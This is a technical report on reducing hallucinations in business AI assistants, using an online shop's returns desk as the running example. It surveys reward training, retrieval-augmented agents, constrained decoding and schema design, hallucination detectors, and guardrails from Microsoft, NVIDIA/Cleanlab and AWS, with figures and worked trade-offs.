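The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Training the model accounted for 10 percentage points of this. Retractions and corrections contributed 13 points directly and another 35 through their effect on the rest of the answer, because the model made fewer errors after a correction appeared in its text. The reduction was 31% when corrections were not inserted while the model was still writing.

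A company that used the trained model without the probes would therefore get a 10% reduction. But training also made the corrections better. The untrained model with probes and corrections achieved roughly a 31% reduction, so training may add up to 27 percentage points when combined with them. Some of that gain comes from choosing among 32 responses.

When it ran without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims as the original (63.4 and 63.6 per answer), so it hadn't simply learned to say less. The probes caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinated. Of the hallucinations the probes caught, the model fixed 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

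Rewards from probes cost about $3,800 for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for rewards from Gemini with web search. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't get when they use a closed model over the internet. Gemini also graded the final results, so the probes and the test may share its mistakes, although the researchers checked samples by hand. The questions tested the model's memory, but a shop would need probes that detect claims its documents don't support.

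### Reward training with retrieved documents

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, tested reward training in a system that answers from documents. Its three parts, called agents, rewrite the question, select passages and write the answer. Reinforcement learning trains all three with a shared reward. Most of the reward measures word overlap with a reference answer, and a small penalty comes from a classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of falsehood.

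The test used RAGTruth, a collection of questions with retrieved passages. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer contained a claim that the passages didn't support. The table gives the share of answers with at least one such claim for three base models.

| System | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 51.3% | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| Retrieval with supervised fine-tuning | 53.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
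| MA-RAG (several agents, no reward training) | 33.0% | 35.3% | 37.6% |
| MMOA-RAG (several agents, overlap reward) | 32.0% | 30.3% | 31.0% |
| New system (overlap reward and penalty) | 21.2% | 24.7% | 27.7% |

All three models hallucinated more after supervised fine-tuning than with plain retrieval, although the difference was under two points for two of them. With Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning also raised the overlap score, which measures how well answers match the reference, from 34.7 to 44.5. A company that tracked only this score would have seen a clear improvement and missed the extra hallucinations.

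The reward-trained systems had much lower hallucination rates, but the rewards don't explain the whole difference. MA-RAG, which has no reward training, achieved most of the reduction by dividing the work among agents. MMOA-RAG is a closer comparison, and the new system's advantage over it ranges from 3 to 11 points. Jia and colleagues also ran their own system without the penalty, but they report only answer quality for that version, not the hallucination rate. Answer length may also matter, because the new system is instructed to answer as briefly as possible.

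The reward can penalize a model for correctly saying that the passages don't contain the answer. In one example, the question was why a grand duke's wife died, and none of the selected passages gave the cause. The system answered "not mentioned", which was grounded. The reference answer was "stroke", so the overlap score was zero, and the classifier added a penalty. A shop that trained its model with this reward would teach it to guess whenever the search fails.

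### When staff feedback makes a poor reward

Customer support departments already produce many apparent preference pairs, because staff accept or overrule their AI tools' suggestions. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) tried to use these pairs for DPO in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*. Their model predicts a support worker's next action, such as clicking a button or sending a message. When a worker overruled a suggestion, the researchers treated the worker's action as preferred and the model's as rejected. Accuracy fell from 76.03% after supervised fine-tuning to 69.97% after DPO, and to 68.73% after a related method, anchored preference optimization.

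Borovkov and colleagues suspect three causes. The pairs came only from cases where staff had intervened, which are harder than ordinary ones. About 37% of rejections reflected personal preference or optional steps, so the rejected action was often acceptable. Some pairs repeated the same pattern, such as a worker clicking a button where the model had suggested a message. The model could reduce its loss by favouring clicks in general, without learning when a click was right.

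This result shows that preference training can damage a working model when the pairs don't reflect what the company wants. DPO's effect on hallucination is unclear, because accuracy here means agreement with what the worker did. A model can click the wrong button without stating anything false, or send a message at the right moment but include an invented refund period.

Using 40,000 of the same corrections as targets for supervised fine-tuning, alongside 170,000 ordinary examples, raised accuracy on previously rejected cases from 14.9% to 25.7%. Accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed.

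A company can also use preference pairs for style and address hallucination by other means. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, Wang and Ge (2026) trained a model to reply to hotel reviews and found that it invented facts about guests and hotels. They traced this to the training examples, in which managers' replies mentioned facts missing from the reviews. They added those facts to the inputs so that the model no longer had to invent them, and used preference pairs to teach it which replies would satisfy customers.

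## Structural constraints: making some false outputs impossible

A structural constraint can rule out invented order numbers because the shop's software enforces it on every answer. Training can only make them less likely. The software can check only mechanical facts, such as whether an order number exists, not whether it belongs in a particular answer.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding applies such a rule while the model is writing. The shop supplies a schema, which lists the fields of the answer and the values each field may take. The answer is usually in JSON, a text format that other software can read. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the procedure:

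1. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as valid text.
2. Before each token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next, given the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, and the software picks the next token from them.

Suppose an order-status field allows only "processing", "shipped" and "delivered", but the parcel is delayed. Without constraints, the model would write "delayed" with 60% probability, "shipped" with 25%, "processing" with 10% and "delivered" with 5%. If each word is a single token, the software removes "delayed" and divides the other probabilities by their total, 0.40. The probability of "shipped" rises from 25% to 0.25/0.40 = 62.5%.

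The result can be worse when words consist of several tokens. Suppose "delayed" and "delivered" both begin with the token "del". That token has a probability of 65%, and the constraint allows it because "delivered" starts with it. Once the model has written "del", it can only continue with "ivered".

| Status | Without constraints | One token per word | Shared first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | 60% | 0% | 0% |
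| Shipped | 25% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Processing | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Delivered | 5% | 12.5% | 65% |

The customer would then probably read that the missing parcel has arrived, the status to which the model gave the lowest probability. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this kind of masking myopic because it checks only whether the next token is legal. Rescaling the probabilities of whole outputs would avoid the problem, but doing this exactly is impractical, so the available methods approximate it. The shop can fix the problem more simply by adding "delayed" to the list.

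Constrained decoding is very effective at enforcing the format. In OpenAI's tests on complex schemas, a model trained to follow them succeeded 93% of the time, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists two exceptions: the model may refuse for safety reasons or reach its length limit before it finishes. Constrained decoding adds little delay. OpenAI's software typically took under 10 seconds to process a new schema and only had to do so once, and *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained decoding.

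A valid format is weak evidence that the values are right. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best one got only 83.0% of the values right when working from text.

### Names, numbers, quotations and procedures

Four other constraints limit what the model can make up. Each leaves a related error in place.

| Constraint | Error it removes | Error that remains |
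|---|---|---|
| Order numbers must exist in the database | An invented order | Another customer's order |
| Code calculates the refund deadline | A slip in arithmetic | A deadline based on the wrong delivery date |
| Software copies the policy sentence | A misquotation | An exact quotation that doesn't support the answer |
| The returns procedure is fixed, and the model fills in slots | A skipped or invented step | A wrong value in a slot |

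The shop can list valid names and identifiers in the schema when there are few of them, and check the model's output against its catalogue when there are many. A schema can easily leave gaps, as shown by an example in OpenAI's 2024 announcement for an assistant that looks up a customer's orders. The model can search only the "orders" table and request only seven listed columns, but the schema accepts any text as the name of the column to filter by, so the model could still invent one. The schema also doesn't restrict the search to the customer who is asking, so the shop's software should add that restriction using the customer's login. Even then, the model could pick the wrong one of the customer's own orders.

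Software shouldn't silently replace an unknown name with the closest real one. If a model outputs a Rust package name that doesn't exist, for example, the real package with the most similar name may not be the one the programmer needs.

For numbers, the model can write "You can return these until [deadline]", and code can fill in the deadline by reading the delivery date from the order record and adding 30 days. However, *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that an active JSON grammar can make it impossible for a model to write the tags that call a tool. A model that can't look up the delivery date may guess it. The shop can avoid this by running its lookups first and applying the grammar only to the final answer.

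The shop can keep quotations exact by numbering the sentences on its policy page. The model gives a sentence number and the software inserts the text, so the wording is always right, but the sentence may still be irrelevant. In an example from *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B had to extract at least three requests from an email that contained only one. It returned the request, a sentence of background and "Thanks, Alan". All three are real text from the email, so catching the error requires checking what the text means.

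In a fixed workflow, the software decides the sequence of steps: identify the order, read the delivery date, apply the refund rule and offer the outcome. The model only fills slots such as the order number and the reason for the return, much as DoorDash's support system uses a structured "case state". The model can still fill a slot incorrectly. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), when small models had to fill in a strict schema for a tool call, every call was valid but only 48.0% were correct, 43.5 points fewer than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only mistake was a wrong duration. A shop can reduce the harm from such errors by asking the customer to confirm the order and outcome before it acts.

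### Real and invented steps at ServiceNow

ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office processes, built an early commercial example. Its tool turns a plain-English request into a workflow, such as logging each new issue and copying it to another table. Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024), in *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count a step or database table as hallucinated if it doesn't exist. Models can't simply memorise the real ones, because there are tens of thousands of possible steps and customers add their own, so the system retrieves matching steps and tables and the model can copy their names.

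The table shows results for a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. The familiar requests resemble its training data, and the others come from different customers' systems. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how well the steps match the expected ones.

| Requests | Retrieval | Invented steps | Invented tables | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | No | 13.7% | 20.6% | 0.669 |
| Familiar | Yes | 1.9% | 4.2% | 0.672 |
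| From other systems | No | 2.0% | 42.8% | 0.629 |
| From other systems | Yes | 1.8% | 6.6% | 0.714 |

On familiar requests, retrieval removed 86% of the invented steps, but the overlap hardly changed. This suggests the real steps that replaced them were often not what the user wanted. On requests from other systems, the model invented few steps even without retrieval. It had been trained with suggestions, and without them it used steps it knew from training. Its workflows were worse, although the rate of invented steps barely changed.

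Béchard and Marquez Ayala note that a grammar could guarantee that every step exists but couldn't supply the knowledge of which steps to use. In one case, a user wanted to send a Slack message, but the search missed the Slack step, so the model used a general notification step, which any catalogue check would accept. The deployed system marked nonexistent steps and asked users to fix them. A later ServiceNow paper, *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025), extends retrieval to column names and values. Its model first writes an outline of the workflow and then fills in each step's inputs separately.

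### Turning known errors into rules for UML diagrams

A UML class diagram shows what kinds of things a software system handles and how they relate. Software can check that the diagram's code is valid, but not that the diagram matches the written requirements. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the requirements said that a film shop orders films it doesn't have. In its reasoning, the model added a class for suppliers, which the requirements never mention.

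The researchers studied 60 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and sorted the errors into 11 types. About 48% of errors arose when the model turned its reasoning into code, for instance when it left out an account number it had planned to include. 31% departed from the requirements, and 21% were in the reasoning itself. In 20 traces from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 6% of errors arose when the model turned its reasoning into code, and 57% departed from the requirements. A company that writes rules based on one model's errors should therefore repeat the analysis when it changes models.

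Rahmanian and colleagues then added rules to the prompt aimed at the last two groups of errors. The model had to quote the text that justified each class, give quantities only where the text supported them, and reread the requirements before finishing. In another version, the model also checked its finished code against its reasoning. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a diagram's elements that are correct with the share of required elements that it includes.

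| Model | Plain prompt | With rules | With rules and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5% | 89.9% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6% | 86.1% | 86.9% |

The rules raised scores by 4.0 points on average, and the review brought no consistent further gain. One likely reason is that the review compared the code with the model's own reasoning, so it would preserve any error in that reasoning. The test covered only 13 diagrams per model. The plain prompt was also minimal, so a different detailed prompt might have produced some of the same gain.

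These rules were instructions, which a model can fail to follow. Software could enforce one of them by rejecting any class whose quotation isn't in the requirements, but this wouldn't ensure that the quotation supports the class. DeepSeek-R1 often repeated a requirement word for word and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In one trace, it quoted a statement that requirements and systems are created and updated during a project, then concluded, without support from the text, that they couldn't exist without the project.

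### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

A strict format may also make a model worse at working out the answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats could reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks but improve it on classification, where the answer is one of a few labels.

Lee and colleagues measured separately how asking for a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. Six open models averaged 61.5% on science, mathematics and logic questions when they answered freely. Their accuracy fell to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and to 55.7% when constrained decoding enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, but enforcement could still reduce it. With an enforced XML format, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field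 with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the harm from a required format depends on how close a task is to the model's limits. On hard mathematics problems, a long JSON form left Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy at about 89% but cut Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.7% to 52.5%. Much of Haiku's drop came from answers that hit the length limit, and quadrupling the limit brought its accuracy back to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without hitting the limit. On easy problems, no format significantly changed any model's accuracy. Fan also cites an analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

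The evidence suggests that strict formats do little harm to a strong model on an easy task, and a refund decision based on one date and three rules is probably easy. The risk is greater for a small model handling a complicated insurance claim. But these tests measured accuracy on exam-style questions, not how often a format causes hallucination.

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely first and then put the answer into the required format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, doing this in two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with the one-step method and worsened it in 2. In Fan's tests, it recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. The second call adds cost and delay, and the model can make a mistake when copying its answer into the required format.

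A version that needs only one call puts a reasoning field before the answer field. The reasoning comes first because the model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning placed after the answer can't inform it. GPT-4o scored 17% on Fan's hard problems when the form had only an answer field, and 59% when it also had a reasoning field. Models that reason before they write a visible answer already separate the two steps. This separation improved accuracy in 43 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and worsened it in 11.

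### Why a required field can cause invention

Suppose the shop's returns form requires a reason and allows only "wrong size", "faulty" and "changed mind". A customer writes, "I'd like to send these back." The model may put almost all its probability on answers saying that no reason was given, but constrained decoding removes those answers and rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model must then record a reason the customer never gave.

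Usman (2026) tested this in *PhantomFill* with social media posts that showed, for example, 12,400 likes but none of the replies. The models had to describe how people had reacted, either in prose or in a JSON form. One version of the form allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in each field, and the other didn't. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction.

| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form without it |
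|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction unless the form offered no alternative. Haiku, and usually Opus, avoided inventing one in the strict form by refusing to fill it in, which a company's software would treat as a malfunction. The prompt requested these formats but didn't enforce them. When Usman enforced the form on five open models, they never used "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in the fields describing the reaction, although the grammar allowed it.

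A second test used support tickets for calls without transcripts. GPT-5.5 invented a value for the required sentiment field, such as "frustrated", in all 20 cases. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quote was available. When the ticket included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly. Usman's examples are artificial, and a model's behaviour varied between the two tests. Sonnet, for example, invented no customer sentiment in the second.

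Requiring a minimum number of items has a similar effect. Barali and Paudel tested eight open models on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and medical case reports. When a document contained fewer items than the schema requested, the models listed too many in 55.4% of cases, compared with 34.5% when the schema gave no number. About half of the extra entries would pass a check that their text appears in the document. When software enforced the minimum, 90.1% of lists were too long, and allowing "N/A" reduced this only to 51.0%. Sending a short list back with an error message also increased padding, raising the share of padded lists from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B.

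A schema should therefore allow "unknown" wherever the source may lack the answer, and it shouldn't set a minimum that some documents can't meet. A field can still be required as long as its value may be empty. In OpenAI's example for extracting tasks from meeting notes, every task must have a due-date field, but the field can be null if the notes give no date.

The shop also has to test whether its model uses the "unknown" option. It can score the model as *ExtractBench* (2026) does, giving credit for leaving a field empty when the document has no value for it and counting any value there as a hallucination. The test should include messages that state a reason, to catch needless use of "unknown". The software then needs a next step for "unknown", such as asking the customer why they want to return the shoes.

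## Checking the answer before it is shown

Structural constraints can't establish whether a sentence about returns is true, so the shop also needs a guardrail to compare each draft with the evidence. Suppose the draft reads, "You can return the boots for a refund within 30 days. This includes sale items, and postage is free." A typical guardrail takes four steps:

1. Split the draft into claims. Each has to make sense alone, so "this includes sale items" becomes "customers can return sale items for a refund within 30 days".
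2. Find evidence for each claim, usually the most similar passage among the retrieved pages.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
4. Pass the draft, rewrite it, delete a claim, ask the model for a new draft or send the case to a person.

If the second step finds the general refund rule but not the sentence that excludes sale items, the detector can't detect the contradiction. The best action in the fourth step depends on the error. If the page states that customers pay postage, the system can rewrite the draft's claim about postage to match. It can delete an unsupported remark that the customer doesn't need, but deleting a condition may make a true answer misleading. The system can write a new draft if most of the old one is wrong, and a person should take over if the pages don't contain the answer.

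The guardrail also has to combine its results for individual claims into a decision about the whole answer. One method in *HalluScan* averages the probabilities that the evidence supports each claim and subtracts the average from 1. If 19 claims have a probability of 98% and one has 3%, the answer's hallucination score is 0.07, compared with 0.02 if all 20 claims had 98%. Using the lowest probability instead of the average would raise the score to 0.97 and expose the weak claim.

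NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* demonstrates a simpler guardrail for an online shop. The guardrail gives the whole draft a trust score between 0 and 1 and sends the case to a person if the score is below 0.7. When a customer asked about returning nose rings, the assistant drafted a reply saying that the policy excluded jewellery. The policy mentions only earrings, and the guardrail stopped the draft, which scored 0.58. Another customer asked for a phone number, which the policy doesn't give, and the assistant drafted a reply saying that it couldn't provide one. This reasonable reply scored 0.45, and the guardrail stopped it too. A guardrail can block the abstentions that a company has trained its model to make.

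### What each kind of detector can catch

| Detector | What it needs | What it tends to miss | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Source text | Wrong details on the right topic | Very low |
| Entailment model | Source text | Errors that take reasoning over long texts to find | About 0.1 to 1 second |
| Trained span detector | Source text and thousands of answers with marked errors | Errors unlike those in its training data | About 0.1 to 1 second |
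| LLM judge | Source text and a good prompt | Subtle errors of logic | Often 2 seconds or more |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Several extra answers | Errors the model repeats | 5 to 10 times the cost of one answer |
| Signals inside a model | A model whose internal activity is accessible, and marked answers | Errors unlike those in its training data | About 0.1 to 0.2 seconds |

Text similarity is the weakest of these checks, because an answer that wrongly promises 60 days resembles the refund page almost as closely as one that correctly promises 30. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested a detector based mainly on similarity, set to catch about 95% of hallucinations. It raised no false alarms when the hallucinations were correct answers to other questions, but on 300 answers from RAGTruth, which contains errors that models actually made, it flagged 88% of the sound ones. On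 another test set, embeddings flagged every sound answer, while GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge flagged 7%. The judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations, but embeddings set to catch the same share would still have flagged about 78% of sound answers. The study was small, and detectors trained on real errors do much better than those it tested.

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. It can't tell a false claim from a true one that the source doesn't mention, as *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out. An LLM judge can at least separate contradictions from unsupported claims. In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier describe a judge at the monitoring company Datadog that lets customers flag both or only contradictions. A shop should normally flag both, since an invented exception to its policy is costly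 even if no page contradicts it.

The Datadog judge lists every possible disagreement between the answer and the source. For each one, it quotes both texts and classifies the disagreement. It can drop a disagreement from the list if the quotes turn out to agree. The judge first writes its reasoning as free text, and a smaller model then puts the result into a fixed format.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compares several detectors on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers, 34.9% of which contained hallucinations. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random answer with a hallucination a higher score than a random answer without one, so guessing would score 0.5. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged answers that contain hallucinations.

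| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, an entailment model | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Small LLM judge (Qwen2.5 3B) | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect-large, a trained span detector | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on a 14-billion-parameter model | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Span detector and probe averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The small judge did badly because it almost never labeled a claim unsupported, and the researchers tried only one prompt. With GPT-4o and a careful prompt, Biswas and Vernier reached an F1 of 0.810 on the same test set. The prompt also affects which errors a judge makes. With Biswas and Vernier's prompt, GPT-4o had a precision of 78.8% and a recall of 83.3%, while with another company's prompt it had 90.5% and 68.1%.

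Unlike Goodfire's probe, the probe in this test reads the internal activity of a separate model as that model processes the documents, question and answer, so it can check answers from a closed model. It needed 15,090 answers with marked errors for training, and it depends on the model it reads.

Detectors based on repeated answers need no source text. As *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) explains, the SelfCheckGPT method counts how many extra answers contradict the first one. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and computes

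entropy = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. If the shop's model answers "30 days" three times and "14 days" twice, the entropy is 0.67. If all five answers agree, it is zero. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method detects only some hallucinations, those known as confabulations, where answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the model reads an outdated page and answers "60 days" five times, the entropy is also zero.

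### Why most blocked answers may be sound

Suppose 5% of the shop's drafts contain a hallucination. The detector has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are bad, and the guardrail blocks 40 and shows 10. Of the 950 sound drafts, it blocks 47.5 and shows 902.5. Customers therefore see 912.5 answers, of which 1.1% are bad. Of the 87.5 blocked drafts, 54% are sound.

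With *b* for the share of drafts that are bad, *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formulas are

bad share of answers shown = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

sound share of drafts blocked = (1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *br*]

The table keeps the same detector and varies the share of bad drafts.

| Bad drafts | Bad answers among those shown | Sound drafts among those blocked | Sound drafts blocked per error caught |
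|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 1.1% | 54% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 86% | 6.2 |
| 0.2% | 0.04% | 97% | 31 |

If better retrieval and training cut the share of bad drafts from 5% to 1%, the guardrail blocks about six sound drafts for each bad one. Blocking is then worthwhile only if showing a bad draft does more than about six times as much harm as withholding a sound one. The shop can raise the score at which it blocks a draft, which blocks fewer sound drafts but lets more bad ones through.

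A single accuracy figure hides this choice. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with "decision models", which return only a verdict and a probability. On RAGTruth, three judges scored between 82.5% and 82.7% in balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound answers passed. The last two columns of the table show the effect of their error rates on 1,000 drafts, 5% of them bad.

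| Judge | Recall | False alarm rate | Bad answers shown | Sound drafts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 3 | 274 |
| jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 10 | 137 |
| pplx | 68.5% | 3.2% | 16 | 30 |

GPT-6 Sol blocks more than a quarter of sound answers. It might suit a medical advice system with staff to review its drafts, but that error rate would make a shop's assistant nearly useless. The decision model pplx also costs less than 1% as much as GPT-6 Sol and takes 0.34 seconds instead of 2.

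Combining cheap judges helps if they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues got the best results on RAGTruth by using pplx for most cases and a second model for those where pplx was least confident, which raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%. A majority vote of three models did worse than pplx alone because the two weaker models could outvote it. DoorDash also checks its support answers in two steps.

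Better earlier layers may also leave errors that are harder to detect. In the test by Rathmayr and colleagues, the span detector's AUROC was 0.885 on answers by Llama-2-13B but 0.767 on answers by GPT-4. The share of bad answers was 46% for Llama-2-13B and 9.3% for GPT-4, but a lower share doesn't in itself reduce AUROC, so GPT-4's errors seem to have been harder to spot. The probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, partly for this reason and partly because precision falls when errors are rare. A company should therefore measure its detector on drafts from its complete system, not on a benchmark full of older models' mistakes.

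### Microsoft's detection and rewriting service

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that Microsoft built into its products to check a model's output against the source text. One component looks for names, places and dates that the source doesn't support. An entailment model compares each output with the source, and a span detector marks suspect words. Decision trees then combine the results into a single score, and GPT-4 rewrites the outputs that fail.

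The researchers tested the detectors separately on 1,400 summaries.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, places and dates | 49.6% | 39.7% | not reported |
| Entailment model | 53.9% | 59.1% | 1.2 seconds |
| Span detector | 61.0% | 66.8% | 1.3 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 60.4% | 66.2% | 7.9 seconds |

The span detector matched GPT-4, which had labelled the detector's training examples, and took about a sixth of the time. Checking names alone would miss most errors. Wang and colleagues examined hallucinated outputs by hand and found that new names and similar details accounted for only 5% of the errors that could be disproved from the source.

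Microsoft first blocked outputs that failed the check, which were 3.2% of a month's traffic. Rewriting those outputs reduced the blocked share to 0.58%. This figure counts only the outputs that the system still flagged after rewriting. It leaves out errors the system never flagged, so it doesn't measure the share of hallucinated outputs that reached users.

A test with a human reviewer gives a better idea of how well the service works. The service flagged 25 of 630 bullet points in summaries, and the reviewer agreed with 15 of the flags. That is a precision of 60%, but with so few flags the true figure could plausibly be from about 40% to 77%. The rewriter fixed 10 of the 15 errors. Precision in production was above 80% when GPT-4 judged the flags, but GPT-4 had also labelled the detectors' training data. The detectors had probably learned some of its mistakes, which a test graded by GPT-4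 would count as correct.

Microsoft accepted weaker corrections in return for faster rewrites. In an offline test, a prompt that made GPT-4 reason at length and rewrite the entire text fixed 66.0% of hallucinations and used 587 tokens on average. A prompt that replaced only the faulty sentences fixed 44.7% and used 130 tokens. The check typically took 1.2 seconds, and a rewrite added nearly 5 seconds for the few outputs that needed one.

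### RAGLens and the value of specific feedback

To correct an answer, a system must first find what is wrong with it. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, which finds suspect words from a model's internal activity. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, translates that activity into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For example, one feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active when an answer gave an age of 34 although the source mentioned no age.

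RAGLens records the highest value that each feature reaches in an answer and keeps the features that best predict hallucination. It adds up their separate contributions to get a score, so it can trace a high score back to particular features and words. On RAGTruth answers by Llama-2-7B, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method that read the model's internal activity.

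The researchers then asked Llama-2-7B to revise 450 of its answers. After a warning that the answer might be hallucinated, 29 of them no longer triggered another RAGLens detector, based on Llama 3.1 8B. When the feedback also pointed to the suspect words, the number rose to 36. These counts come from the detector rather than human review, so they don't show that the revised answers were correct.

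Two people checked a sample of 45 answers and found hallucinations in 71.1% of the originals, 62.2% after a warning and 55.6% after more specific feedback. When GPT-4o judged all 450 answers, the rate fell less, from 37.8% to 36.4% after a warning and 34.2% after specific feedback. Specific feedback led to the lowest rate with every judge, but most of the hallucinated answers remained hallucinated. Llama-2-7B is an old, small model, and a stronger one might benefit more from the same feedback.

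The detector's performance also depends on its training data. A version trained on news summaries scored only 0.533 on RAGTruth, close to guessing. Companies with unusual texts may have to train their own detector, as Abridge did for its medical notes.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Some policies consist of rules precise enough for formal logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a guardrail called Automated Reasoning checks for such cases. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

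1. Before launch, a language model translates the policy into variables and logical rules. For the shop, one rule might be "if more than 30 days have passed since delivery, no refund". Staff can test and correct the result.
2. When a draft arrives, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, such as "40 days since delivery" and "refund allowed". By default, all three translations have to agree.
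3. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical formulas, determines whether the rules prove the conclusion, contradict it or leave it open.
4. The system returns its finding with the relevant rules, or with one scenario in which the answer is right and another in which it is wrong.

In the researchers' example, a park charges $50 but offers a low-season price, a senior discount and credits sold below face value. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in low season, and a chatbot answers no. Two Claude models accepted this answer, but the solver found that buying $15 of credit for $9 lowers the total, including tax, to $35.34.

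AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure without defining it. The nearest match in the research is what An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

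In their test of 1,689 decisions, the system approved 10 wrong answers, for a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers. The table compares the system with other checkers on the same test and with a rule that rejects everything.

| Checker | Soundness | Ordinary accuracy | Valid answers approved | Wrong answers among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 99.4% | 42.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
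| Three LLM judges, all agreeing | 98.2% | 52.9% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| MiniCheck | 88.5% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 17.0% |
| Reject everything | 100% | 33.0% | 0% | none approved |

A checker can therefore score well on soundness by approving very few answers. If 5% of the shop's drafts were bad and the error rates stayed the same, Automated Reasoning checks would approve about 143 of 1,000 drafts, one of them bad. It would withhold approval from the other 857, although 94% of those would be good. That could be acceptable for loan offers if staff handle the withheld drafts, but not for a busy returns desk.

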